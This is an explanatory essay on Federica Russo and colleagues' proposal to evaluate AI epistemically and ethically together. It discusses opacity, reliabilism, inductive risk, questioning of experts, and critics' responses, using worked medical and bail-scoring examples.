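# Federica Russo's argument that trustworthy AI needs joint epistemic and ethical evaluation

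## Why AI ethics and AI epistemology were separate debates before 2022

Federica Russo is a philosopher of science and technology who has held the Westerdijk Chair at Utrecht University since 2023. Her staff profile, *Prof. dr. F. (Federica) Russo*, describes research on causation and on the methods of the health and social sciences. Her 2022 book, *Techno-Scientific Practices*, is about how instruments help produce scientific knowledge. She argues that a single inquiry should cover both whether people have good reason to believe an AI system and whether the system embodies acceptable values. In her view, this inquiry should give both questions equal weight at every stage from design to use.

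In *Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI* (2022), Federica Russo, the political philosopher Eric Schliesser and the argumentation specialist Jean Wagemans argued for evaluating AI epistemically and ethically together, an approach they called "epistemology-cum-ethics". They offered it as a remedy because they saw the ethics and epistemology of AI as "largely disconnected".

People working on the ethics of AI asked whether algorithms treat people fairly and who is responsible for the harm when they do not. By 2022 this debate had a widely used overview, published by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues in 2016, and official documents such as an EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The epistemology of AI, which studies whether and why we are justified in believing an AI system's output, grew largely out of the philosophy of science. The typical system there was a climate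 model or a particle detector, whose output did not affect anyone's liberty.

The word "transparency" appeared in both debates. Those who wanted fair AI often asked for a "glass box", a system that people can understand. But it was computer scientists and philosophers of science who studied what it takes to understand a computational system, so Russo and colleagues thought the demand for fairness and the theory of transparency were never properly connected.

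### Opacity and the attempts to see inside

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Under the usual definition, from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that matters for believing the result. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) distinguishes two forms of the problem. A person may lack access to the steps because the machine generates and discards them too quickly, or may have access but be unable to survey them because checking them all would take longer than anyone has. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque when the nature of the knower makes full knowledge of it impossible, and most computation in science is essentially opaque to human beings.

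Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make such systems intelligible. One well-known method, LIME, queries a classifier on variations of a single case and fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the outputs, without examining the classifier's inner workings. If a diagnostic program predicts that a patient has the flu, LIME can show that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards the diagnosis and "no fatigue" against it. The doctor can then weigh these reasons. However, the program itself may have combined thousands of tiny factors, and the simple model approximates it only for cases close to that patient's.

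In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel considers only the opacity that troubles skilled builders and users, setting aside trade secrets and laypeople's lack of training. Some physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have this trouble with learned algorithms that sort particle collisions. The software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second, and nobody can reconstruct why it classed a given one as uninteresting. Creel distinguishes three things a person can know about a program, each of which can be known without the others. Suppose a court uses a program to score defendants for bail.

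- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm. In the bail program, the score rises with every earlier arrest and falls with age, and anyone above a fixed score counts as high risk.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries the algorithm out. Say the programmer borrowed a routine that reads a blank age field as zero. The court knows the rule perfectly well, and defendants with incomplete files still come out as newborns, hence as very high risks.
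- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with this machine and these data. If the local police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, the arrest counts carry that skew into the score. Reading the rule or the code will not reveal it.

The example of the borrowed routine is hypothetical, but such errors do occur. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey ran one calculation through two standard software packages and found coding errors that their whole field had missed. Neural networks pose a harder problem because an engineer could trace how every artificial neuron responds to an image and still not know what rule the network had learned.

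Creel uses the skewed arrest counts as an example and correctly treats them as a classic case of bad data producing bad results. Run transparency would let an inspector find out how the police gathered the records. But whether a court may use such records against anyone is a further question, which a philosopher of science could reasonably leave to ethicists.

### Believing a system without seeing inside

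Other philosophers thought that a belief could be justified without transparency. Durán and Formanek drew on the epistemologist Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrated this with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism applies this idea to computer simulations. Someone is justified in believing a proposition about a simulation's results if the belief comes from a reliable simulation, however opaque the computation was.

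Everything now hangs on how anyone can tell that the simulation is reliable. Goldman's theory does not require an answer, since it is enough that the process is reliable in fact. Durán and Formanek wanted more, because scientists plainly do worry about their methods. A simulation of residential segregation is untrustworthy if its starting positions come from a faulty random-number generator, even if the rest of the program is impeccable. So they asked for reasons, and named four sources from which reasons can come:

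- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which looks for a result that recurs across models of quite different construction;
- the history of what has worked and what has failed;
- expert knowledge.

They considered verification and validation the strongest of these sources, because they have a mathematical basis, and expert knowledge alone rather weak. They had no measure of how much each source contributes, and they conceded that they could not say where the chain of using one reliable process to support another ends.

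None of the four sources concerns the people whom a result affects. This does not matter in a simulation of colliding galaxies, but it does in the bail program. Validation would compare the program's scores with later arrests by the same police, so skewed scores could pass by matching a skewed record.

Durán (2025) rebuilt the view in *Beyond transparency*, extending it from simulations to machine learning and sorting what he now calls reliability indicators into three types. The first, technical performance, includes validation, benchmarks and the treatment of errors. The second, computer-based scientific practice, concerns how well the algorithm connects with the theories, concepts and expertise of its field. The third, the social construction of reliability, includes debate, replication, the acceptance or rejection of the algorithm by different communities, and the realization of intended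 values.

Durán's test case is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used over 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán reads this as about 95 per cent of faces classified correctly, but strictly it is the chance that the network ranks a random face from the criminal group above a random face from the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had not simply memorized its examples. Durán rejects the system despite its strong technical performance, because criminality is a legal and social category with contested foundations, and no accepted body of knowledge supports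 inferring it from the distance between a person's eyes.

Durán also argues that transparency would not have helped, since it is circular to justify the network's output by citing the functions that produced it. This seems to dismiss transparency too quickly. He allows in a footnote that a defender of explainable AI could use an explanation to show that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant, which would be a useful reason to disbelieve its output. The case does not show which of the two approaches is better, and Durán does not claim that it does.

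Durán now makes the weight of an indicator depend partly on the values at stake, including non-epistemic ones, which is the more relevant change for the debate between ethics and epistemology. The published version, Durán (2026) in *Beyond Transparency*, goes slightly further than the preprint by replacing reliable algorithms with reliable "algorithmic systems", which include their social surroundings. The 2018 list had no such entries.

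There was some overlap between the debates before 2022. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021), Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma discussed medical AI, where doubts about opacity are mixed with worries about bias, responsibility and patient autonomy. They argued that reliability gives doctors a reason to trust an outcome even without transparency. By then, quite a few writers had reasoned from what we can or cannot know about a system to what follows morally. Hardly anyone had asked how moral considerations bear on what we are entitled to believe. "Largely disconnected" is therefore a fair description of the debates on that last question, but an exaggeration about the moral consequences of what we can know.

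### Values in the weighing of evidence

Philosophers of science had already debated whether values should affect which hypotheses scientists accept. On the ideal of value-free science, moral and political values may guide the choice of what to study and may forbid cruel experiments, but they must not influence whether a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Richard Rudner objected in the middle of the last century that evidence never proves a hypothesis outright, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to others. Rudner's answer was that stating a probability already means accepting a claim, and Heather Douglas later added that researchers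 face similar choices much earlier, for example when they classify ambiguous data. The same problem arises for the builders of the bail program, who must choose a score above which a defendant counts as high risk. A low cut-off keeps harmless people in jail, while a high one releases some who will do harm, and no amount of data can settle which mistake is worse. Even if the builders followed Jeffrey's advice and gave the judge only a probability, they would still have had to decide which past cases to label as failures.

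In her inaugural lecture at Utrecht, *Diversity and Inclusion as Epistemic Values*, Russo (2024) argues that diversity and inclusion are themselves epistemic values, which belong in the practice of philosophy and science as well as in ethics. This goes further than Rudner's argument from inductive risk, in which values help to settle how much evidence is enough, and one can accept Rudner's claim while doubting Russo's.

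### How Russo came to the problem

Russo described how she reached her argument in a 2023 talk, which the University of Kansas's Center for Cyber-Social Dynamics released as the podcast *Exploring the Future of Human-AI Partnerships in Knowledge Production with Federica Russo*. She began with Greek thinkers, who ranked *episteme*, or knowledge, above *techne*, or craft. In her account, this ranking hardened in the last century into two academic fields, the philosophy of science and the philosophy of technology, each with its own conferences, publications and job advertisements. Philosophers of technology rarely cite Nancy Cartwright, a central figure in the philosophy of science, and philosophers of science seldom read Don Ihde, who is equally central in the philosophy of technology. Russo said that posts in the philosophy of technology usually include ethics, while philosophers of science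 do not much concern themselves with normative questions.

If Russo is right, the split over AI needs no special explanation, because each field took the half of the subject that suited its training. In the talk, she offered this as a practitioner's observation, without citation counts to support it, and she made exceptions for the French tradition in epistemology and for recent philosophers who study science in practice.

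It bothered Russo that her own field overlooked instruments. Molecular epidemiologists, whom she has studied closely, trace exposure and disease at the level of molecules, and they could neither obtain nor analyse their data without machines such as the mass spectrometer. Philosophers tended to describe instruments as mediating between people and the world, or as sharpening human senses. Russo thought both descriptions understated their role. To express what was missing, she took *poiesis*, Greek for making, which the Greeks applied to artefacts, and extended it to the production of knowledge, which in her account people and instruments carry out together.

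The term also has a moral side. Russo draws too on the philosophy of information, in which moral agents help to make the situations they find themselves in, so an ethicist should ask how a situation came about as well as what would be right in it. Russo applies the same idea to people as producers of knowledge. She told the Kansas audience that she developed the concept without AI in mind and only later found it useful there. Bisconti, McIntyre and Russo have since applied it, in *Synthetic Socio-Technical Systems*, to systems such as ChatGPT, which people interact with rather than through.

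In the talk, Russo used the idea to argue against the fatalistic view that little can be done as algorithms acquire agency and autonomy. She said that we also design these algorithms and can decide how much autonomy to give them, so we are responsible both for what we come to know through them and for what they do. Her point is strongest where a designer decides what a system may do without a person's approval. It is weaker for the inner workings of a neural network, because engineers choose the data and the training method but do not write the rule that the network learns.

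Ramón Alvarado, a philosopher who works on computing, challenged Russo on this from the audience. He said that we build such instruments to do what we cannot do, in ways we cannot follow, so the better they become, the less part we have in the knowledge they produce. Humphreys had drawn that conclusion from computer simulation well before language models, and he thought it was too late to go back. Russo said she had no definite stance, but she doubted that a method is a better way of producing knowledge when nobody understands what the machine does. She suggested that we should refuse such a method when the gap grows too wide, since a person who has lost all control is perhaps no longer a partner. Her reply does not refute Humphreys' view as a prediction, but it makes the tolerable degree of opacity something people must decide, which requires them to say what they want to remain responsible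 for.

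## The 2022–2023 proposal to assess the whole process, by experts and non-experts

If people must decide how much opacity to tolerate, someone must also work out who should take part in that decision, and when. Russo and colleagues addressed this in the article that introduced epistemology-cum-ethics, published online in January 2023 and in print in August 2024. They proposed a "double shift of focus", from trusting an AI system's output to trusting the process that leads to it, and from assessment by experts to assessment in which non-experts can also take part.

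Some steps of the argument are implicit. In order, they are roughly these:

1. People who want fair AI want to be able to inspect it, as they could inspect a glass box.
2. Transparency and explainability are technical notions, so an inspection that stops at them leaves out values.
3. Values enter a system at particular points in its design, implementation, use and assessment, and nobody can read them off a single output.
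4. Anyone deciding whether to trust a system should therefore examine the process.
5. Most of the people whom a system affects are not experts, so they need a way of examining it too.

The conclusion is that a single inquiry, open to experts and non-experts, should cover both knowledge and values. This conclusion depends mostly on steps 3 and 5.

### From the output to the process

Durán and Formanek had already considered more than the single output, but the process they described was the computation and the scientific work of checking it. For Russo and colleagues, the process begins when someone decides what the system is for and continues after people start using it. Even if the bail program's computation runs perfectly every time, the process is still bad if the designers chose to build the program on skewed arrest records.

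Testing outputs is still a large part of assessment, and a diagnostic program that repeatedly made wrong diagnoses would fail however carefully its makers had worked. But Russo and her co-authors argue that good outputs are not enough. A patient whom a program correctly clears of skin cancer still doesn't know whether its makers tested it on skin like hers.

Pozzi and Durán (2024) observe in *From ethics to epistemology and back again* that the proposal, unlike much of the literature, does not treat questions of knowledge as prior to questions of ethics. This rules out the familiar division of labour in which engineers first establish that a system works and an ethics board then considers whether to allow it. By the time the board meets, the engineers have already chosen what to predict, which records to learn from and which mistakes to count.

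Both kinds of question come up at every stage. For a hypothetical program that screens hospital patients for a disease, they might include these:

| Stage | Knowledge question | Value question |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Do the training records resemble the patients whom the program will screen? | Is it worse to miss a case or to alarm a healthy person? |
| Implementation | Does the code handle incomplete records as the designers intended? | Is it acceptable to treat a missing entry as a sign of good health? |
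| Use | Do the doctors understand what a score of 0.7 means? | Can a patient contest the result? |
| Assessment | How often is the program wrong about new patients? | Do its mistakes fall more heavily on some groups, and may the hospital accept that? |

Russo and her co-authors separate epistemic and normative questions in principle, and Pozzi and Durán note that the paper classes explainability as epistemic and fairness as normative. In practice, the answers depend on each other. The hospital cannot decide whether the program's mistakes are acceptable until it knows what they are. A judgement about which groups matter can also limit what anyone can know about the program. If nobody thought it important to record patients' ethnicity, nobody can find out later whether the program works worse for an ethnic minority.

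This is a good reason to ask both kinds of question from the start. It is a weaker reason for calling them equally important, as Russo and colleagues also do, because a simulation of colliding galaxies, for example, raises hardly any value questions. "Equal importance" is easier to defend if it means that nobody may skip either kind of question without checking whether it applies, not that every case will raise as many of one kind as of the other.

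Although the framework is for everyone, Russo and colleagues developed it "from the vantage point of the designers". They asked how designers can create the conditions for values to become part of the process, so that "every salient actor involved" can inspect those values at any moment. To meet this demanding standard, designers would at least have to record which data they left out, where they set the cut-off for an alarm, and why, because a patient cannot inspect a decision that nobody wrote down. Patients and doctors surely count as salient, but the case is less clear for patients' relatives or the taxpayers who fund the hospital.

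### Giving reasons to people who are not experts

A patient who reads such a record may still understand little of it. The authors call this an epistemic asymmetry, since one party has the expertise to judge the system and the other does not. To address it, they draw on argumentation theory, Wagemans's field, which studies how people support their claims and how others can test that support.

The form of argument that concerns them is the argument from expert opinion: "p is true because expert E says so". Textbooks sometimes list appeals to authority among the fallacies, but nobody could manage without them, and most are perfectly reasonable. They do go wrong in well-known ways. Argumentation theorists therefore pair the argument with critical questions, which a listener may put to the speaker and which the speaker must be able to answer if the argument is to stand. The best-known list, by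 the philosopher Douglas Walton, has six. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that the screening program is reliable. The patient can ask:

- How much of an expert is the doctor?
- Is the doctor an expert in the right field, which here includes machine learning as well as medicine?
- What exactly did the doctor claim? (Reliable for whom, and at detecting what?)
- Is the doctor trustworthy, or does she have a stake in the program's success?
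- Do other experts agree?
- What evidence does the doctor have?

Someone who knows no statistics can judge the answers to several of these questions. Anyone can understand that a doctor who owns shares in the manufacturer has a motive to praise its product. The question about evidence is harder, because a full answer involves the same technical matters that the patient could not follow.

Some of the questions used to test an expert's authority, such as whether the expert is honest or owns shares in the manufacturer, make sense for the people who built and sold an AI system but not for the system itself. They therefore don't fit an argument that treats the system as the expert, such as "the patient is ill because the program classed her as ill". In the April 2022 preprint, Russo and colleagues said they would use this work on expert authority to show how people can critically test the design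 process. That fits the move away from assessing outputs, since the people who answer the questions are the ones who vouch for the process.

The authors use four dialogues to show that what counts as a good answer depends on who is asking. When two experts talk, one can answer the other with technical reasons, such as how the makers validated the system. The listener can check these reasons, so trust is based on the reasons themselves.

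An expert then gives a patient a technical answer that the patient cannot understand. Even if the answer is true and complete, a patient who accepts it does so because of the expert's standing, and would have found a wrong answer in equally impressive language just as convincing.

The same expert does better by backing the answer with standards, codes or bodies that vouch for the process. The authors call this institutionalization. Trust now rests on institutions, and a patient can find out something about them, such as who wrote the standard and whether anyone independent checks that companies follow it.

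In the last dialogue, two non-experts discuss a refused loan. Neither can give the other a technical reason, and they have no expert to question. To trust the decision, they have to rely on outside backing, such as the rules that bind the lender and the bodies that enforce them.

The contrast between the two conversations with the patient is convincing, but citing a standard helps only if the standard covers what the patient doubts. ISO 13485, for example, is an international standard for quality management at medical device companies. A manufacturer can truthfully cite it to a worried patient, even though it sets no minimum accuracy for a screening program and does not require the program to work equally well for men and women. The patient would have to put the critical questions to the standards body too, asking whether this is its field, what exactly it certified, and who pays it. The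 questioning has to end somewhere, and a sensible place is a body whose record the patient can judge, such as a regulator known to have taken bad products off the market.

The example of the refused loan suggests that non-experts can do more than decide which institutions to rely on. American law entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific reasons. If she learns that an unpaid debt counted against her, she knows whether the debt was hers, which the lender's engineers may not. She can also argue, without any training in statistics, that a debt from her student days should no longer count. This is a stronger argument for including non-experts than the appeal to standards, because a patient who is satisfied by a certificate has hardly assessed anything, whereas the applicant has contributed a fact and a moral argument that the experts may have lacked.

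### How the proposal changed during 2022

The first preprint, deposited in April 2022, had a more technical abstract. In it, Russo and colleagues wrote that they built on computational reliabilism and Creel's account of transparency, used argumentation theory to question experts, and drew on the literature on inductive risk to consider harm to vulnerable people. They announced one shift of focus, from output to process. They already included non-experts as users of a "procedure for assessing the reliability and transparency of algorithmic decision-making", but did not yet present this inclusion as a separate shift.

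In the version accepted that December, the inclusion of non-experts had become the other half of the double shift, and the abstract no longer named any of the theories. The authors had not necessarily given them up. The published article's keywords still include "Critical Questions", "Holistic Model Validation" and "Argumentation from expert opinion", so at least the questioning of experts remained part of the work. The promised "procedure" had become a "framework", a more modest term because a framework may only identify what to look at, without the steps and end point that a procedure should provide.

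The authors also added assessment to design, implementation and use as a stage of the process. In April they had described their approach as a complement to accounts that assess a system ethically after the fact, but the later abstract omits this remark. The two changes go together because, once assessment is a stage that people can inspect, they can question an auditor's choices just as they can a designer's, including the choice of which mistakes to look for.

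The phrase "intersectoral vulnerabilities" in the published abstract is probably a slip. It would ordinarily mean vulnerabilities that cut across sectors such as health and finance. The April abstract refers instead to "intersectionally vulnerable populations", meaning people at risk because several disadvantages overlap, as they may for a poor woman from an ethnic minority. The earlier phrase makes better sense, because a program can have tolerable error rates for women overall and for a minority overall but still do badly for women in that minority, so an assessor has to check the combination.

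In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Dina Babushkina describes the result as an applied ethics framework for designing and auditing AI systems that includes non-experts in the assessment. Her description fits the published abstract better than the April one, which read more like a contribution to epistemology. Russo and her co-authors would presumably want credit for both, and the published keywords reverse the name to "Ethics-cum-Epistemology".

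### The disagreement with Kearns and Roth

If values enter at every stage, they should also be present in accuracy, which seems neutral. The three authors disagree on this point with Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, two computer scientists whose book *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019) is about building social values into software.

Kearns and Roth treat fairness and accuracy as a trade-off. To train a model, a computer searches a large set of possible models for one that makes few mistakes on past cases. Suppose a bank also requires the model to refuse creditworthy applicants equally often in two ethnic groups. Fewer models now qualify, and the best of them cannot be more accurate than the best model in the original set. By tightening the requirement gradually, the bank can plot how much accuracy it loses for each gain in fairness.

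Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans regard what Kearns and Roth call a trade-off as a design choice that promotes values. Even a designer who simply goes for the most accurate model has made choices, usually to count all mistakes alike and to treat the existing records as the truth. Talk of a trade-off can obscure these choices by suggesting that a system is accurate before anyone considers morality, and that fairness is a moral extra that reduces accuracy.

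Kearns and Roth are right that, on a given set of records and with a given measure of accuracy, an added requirement can never improve the best attainable score. But the records themselves may be wrong. Suppose the bank's staff overlooked late payments by customers they liked and recorded the same lateness as default for everyone else. A model that reproduces those records will get a high score. A fairness requirement would lower the score but might bring the model closer to the truth about who repays.

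Both sides think that somebody has to make a value judgement. Kearns and Roth say plainly that the choice of a point on their curve depends on how much people care about fairness and accuracy, which the curve does not show. The two sides disagree about whether that judgement can wait until the engineers have drawn the curve, or whether the engineers already made one when they decided what to measure.

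### How a value judgement enters a claim of reliability

This can happen even when fairness between groups is not at issue. In a hypothetical example that is not from the article, a hospital uses a program with two settings to screen 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 30 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 180 | 45 |
| All mistakes | 190 | 75 |
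| Accuracy | 81% | 92.5% |

Setting B gives 135 fewer false alarms than A, which makes it look more reliable, but it misses 20 more people who are ill. Let *w* be the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed case. Measured in false alarms, A's harm is 10*w* + 180 and B's is 30*w* + 45, so B does less harm when *w* is below 6.75. If a false alarm leads to a second blood test and a missed case is a cancer that becomes untreatable, *w* is surely far higher than that, and the hospital should choose A. If the disease is mild and a false alarm leads to surgery, it should choose B.

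Ranking the settings by accuracy assumes that *w* is 1. That is a value judgement, and in medicine usually a poor one. A program that classed every patient as healthy would be 90 per cent accurate, which is higher than setting A, but it would find no cases. *Ethical and social considerations of applying artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2025), a literature review, similarly concludes in general terms that favouring one kind of error over the other promotes some values over others, and that values can also motivate the choice of a performance measure.

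A statistician could avoid the judgement, much as Jeffrey advised, by declining to rank the settings. She could report that A detects 90 per cent of ill patients and correctly clears 80 per cent of healthy ones, while B detects 70 per cent and clears 95 per cent. Reporting those figures doesn't require weighing harms, and neither would ranking the settings if one made fewer mistakes of both kinds. So not every statement about reliability contains a value judgement. But the hospital has to choose a setting, and it cannot do so from these four figures alone. The statistician also has no special authority over *w*. Patients who have lived through a false alarm may well know more than she does about how bad one is, which is a further reason to consult non-experts.

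The right setting also depends on where doctors use the program. Suppose a general practice adopts it, and only 10 in every 1,000 patients there are ill. If the error rates stay the same, setting A will miss one case and raise 198 false alarms, while B will miss three and raise about 50. B now does less harm unless a missed case is more than about 74 times as bad as a false alarm. Designers who put the figure at 20 would have been right to choose A for the hospital, but the practice would be wrong to keep it, even though the program and the judgement about harm are the same. The practice therefore has to reconsider the designers' choice when it starts to use the program.

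## Responses from allied authors and critics since 2023

Few writers have criticized Russo's proposal directly. The philosophers who discuss the article she wrote with Schliesser and Wagemans mostly share its aims but differ over how to pursue them. The more serious objections come from writers who were arguing about something else, some of whom wrote before the article appeared.

### Pozzi and Durán on ethics that regulates belief

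Pozzi and Durán, who both work at Delft University of Technology, wrote the fullest response. They agree with Russo and her co-authors that ethics and epistemology matter equally and affect each other, but they name three differences between the two papers. First, Pozzi and Durán work through a concrete medical case, whereas Russo and her co-authors consider the whole process in general terms. Second, they examine how the existing literature keeps the two subjects apart, while Russo and her co-authors assume that it does. Third, they hold that epistemology is itself normative because it concerns what a person should believe. They think Russo and her co-authors miss this by classing explainability as epistemic and fairness as normative.

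Part of this last disagreement is about the word "normative", which can mean "moral" or can cover any standard, including standards of good reasoning. Russo and her co-authors could accept that epistemology has standards of its own and still keep their classification. Pozzi and Durán think a moral fact about a situation can change what someone in it ought to believe, and whether they are right is the harder question.

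They examine the 2016 overview by Mittelstadt and colleagues to show that the literature neglects this possibility. The overview sorts concerns about algorithms into six kinds. Three are epistemic concerns that the evidence may be inconclusive, inscrutable or misguided. Two are normative concerns about unfair outcomes and "transformative effects", such as changes in how people understand privacy. The sixth, the difficulty of tracing who is responsible for a harm, is both epistemic and normative.

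In the epistemic group, weak evidence leads to a moral problem. For example, a doctor may not be justified in acting on a correlation found by an algorithm if nobody knows whether it reflects a cause. In the normative group, the overview considers the moral problem by itself. Neither group includes a case where a moral problem is a reason to reconsider the evidence. Pozzi and Durán call this pattern the informativeness account, since epistemology informs ethics but ethics does not influence epistemology. They accept the first direction of influence and want to add the second, in which ethics "regulates" epistemology.

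Their example is software that American doctors use every day to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. The doctors cannot see how it calculates a score, and its proxies may not reflect what drugs the patient actually takes. Because the software grew out of law enforcement, doctors are under pressure to act on the scores anyway. Some have refused patients medication or stopped treating them.

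On the informativeness account, a critic would first establish that the scores rest on poor proxies and then conclude that it is wrong to refuse medication based on them. If ethics also regulates epistemology, the critic can also start from the harm. Wrongly refusing medication leaves a patient in severe pain, so a doctor should demand better evidence before believing that the patient misuses opioids.

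Pozzi and Durán use the software only to show that a program can displace doctors in practice. Their argument for regulation relies on a hypothetical patient. A reliable system calculates an 89 per cent chance that her mole is a melanoma and recommends chemotherapy, with a sound explanation. But chemotherapy often causes anaemia, which may require a blood transfusion, and her values forbid transfusions. They conclude that the doctor may still believe that chemotherapy is the best treatment biologically, but not that it is best for her. In their view, the system should take her values into account and produce a new recommendation, such as surgery.

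If the system cannot do this, the patient will get the same recommendation however often she objects. They call this wrong epistemic objectification, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for treating a person as a mere source of information, like a blood sample, when she could have contributed as an informant. Fricker traced this wrong to prejudice. A program has no prejudices, so they trace it to a system that has no way to use what the patient knows.

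The melanoma case is weaker than it looks. The patient's refusal changes which treatment is best for her, which always depended partly on her values, but it does not change the chance that the mole is cancerous or that chemotherapy would work. A critic could also say that the system merely lacked a relevant fact, since the doctor could have learned about the refusal by asking, as she would ask about an allergy. The opioid scores make a better case because the harm of a mistake affects how much evidence is enough. This is Rudner's argument from inductive risk, and it applies even to patients with ordinary values. Pozzi and Durán also admit that someone still has to work out how to formalize an epistemology flexible enough to respond to values.

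### Believing first and deciding afterwards

Durán himself had defended a rival view with Jongsma in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, where they held that the epistemology of algorithms comes before the ethics. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a reliable algorithm's result, but to be justified in acting on it, she also has to consider the patient's values and her own professional judgement.

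One of their examples is an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If it detects a raised risk, some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety. Others, also for safety, would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the same prediction and still disagree about what to do. In effect, this applies Jeffrey's reply to Rudner to medicine, with the algorithm supplying the probability and people supplying the values.

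The two-step view easily handles the case of the melanoma patient. Her doctor believes that chemotherapy would be most effective, discusses it with her, learns that she would refuse a transfusion, and looks for another treatment. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* recommended that systems rank several suitable treatments, in which case surgery might have been next on the list. Pozzi and Durán reply that the doctor in their example relies so heavily on the system that she may be unable to find an alternative without it. That is a good reason to build a better system, but it does not show that belief and action need to be assessed together.

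A better objection appeared within weeks of the 2021 paper, before Russo's proposal. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accepted that believing a diagnosis differs from treating the patient, but argued that the two are often hard to separate in medicine. A diagnostic algorithm may contain assumptions about what counts as a healthy or normal body. A recommendation of chemotherapy may reflect a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. If the algorithm is opaque, neither doctor nor patient can find that judgement and question it.

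If so, the second step comes too late, because the doctor and patient begin their discussion with a result that already reflects someone else's values. The sepsis example has the same problem, because somebody had to decide how high a risk should trigger a warning before the doctors could disagree about antibiotics.

In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) answered several commentators. They said their list of reliability indicators was open to additions and had no fixed order. They also described medical AI as a socio-technical system, in which doctors' competence matters as well as the design. A doctor should at least be able to tell whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good.

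An open list of indicators could include a check for hidden value judgements, which would answer the objection from Véliz and colleagues. But anyone who makes that check before deciding whether to believe a result is no longer strictly separating the question of what to believe from the question of what to do. Durán's later versions of computational reliabilism partly move in this direction by counting the realization of intended values as an indicator. The two-step view remains good advice for a single consultation, where it makes sense to ask what a test shows before asking what to do about it, but it fits the design of the test much less well.

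### Why the record of outputs still matters

None of these authors raises what may be the simplest objection to moving the focus from outputs to process. A reliable process is one that usually gives correct results, so nobody can tell that a process is reliable without looking at some results. If a hospital knew how carefully a company had built a screening program but not how often the program was right, it could not call the program reliable. Computational reliabilism reflects this, since its original indicators include a history of successes and failures.

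The best reply is that a good track record can be misleading. Babushkina imagines someone who wants to adopt an animal that may be a dog or a wolf. He cannot see it and has only the output of an image classifier with a high reported success rate. But every wolf in the classifier's training photographs was standing in snow, so it learned to detect snow. It does well on similar photographs but could easily misclassify a wolf on grass as a dog.

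A record can also go out of date. Véliz and colleagues describe a cancer program that learns from patients living near a toxic factory. When a scan from that area is unclear, the program rightly tends to diagnose a serious cancer. Then the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the program goes on diagnosing as before. Surgeons may remove tumours that would never have done harm, and the mistake is hard to notice because a patient who did not need the operation looks just like one whom it cured. Véliz and colleagues think only randomized trials would reveal it.

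Both examples show why an assessor needs to know about the process, but neither shows that she can ignore outputs. If she knows about the snow, she can test the classifier on wolves in summer, and if she knows about the factory, she can check recent diagnoses from one neighbourhood. In each case, she uses what she knows about the process to choose better outputs to check. The shift that Russo and her co-authors propose is therefore convincing as an addition to testing outputs, but assessors who relied on it alone would be unable to say whether a system works.

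### Trust in science without full transparency

Examining the process also helps less if the experts behind it cannot explain what their system does. Koskinen (2023) raises this problem for scientific research in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, though she does not direct it at Russo. She starts from the widely held view that modern science depends on trust between scientists. No member of a large team can check everything the others do, and members often lack the expertise to try.

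Trust in this sense is more than reliance, because a colleague who invents data betrays the people who trusted them, rather than just disappointing them as a faulty thermometer would. Scientists also have to trust one another's value judgements, such as which risks of error a colleague has accepted. Using instruments is compatible with this kind of trust as long as some trustworthy person understands how they work and takes responsibility for them. In Koskinen's view, nobody can do that for an opaque AI system, so scientists who use one rely on it blindly.

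This would make critical questions less useful. A patient can ask an expert why a program classified her as ill, but the expert may not know either.

*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024) is the third reply in an exchange with Koskinen that began that January. Peters works at Utrecht University, as Russo does, but does not cite her. He quotes Koskinen as requiring that someone be able to explain, on request, the criteria for individual classifications. He objects that human scientists could not meet this requirement, because their minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan, describe her training and cite her past accuracy. It is reasonable to trust her even though she cannot rule out that some irrelevant feature influenced her unconsciously.

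According to Peters, developers can give similar reasons for an opaque system. They can hide the features that an explanation picks out and see whether the system's performance drops. They can compare several methods of explanation, or remove a feature that should not count and retrain the system. He thinks scientists can trust developers who ensure that a system is:

- accurate;
- verified and validated by AI experts;
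- designed and updated together with scientists in the field;
- monitored and constrained so that it stays reliable;
- accompanied by explanations that are understandable, plausible, consistent and sufficiently faithful to what the system does.

He concedes that current explanation methods may still be far from meeting the last condition, and suggests that trust can come in degrees.

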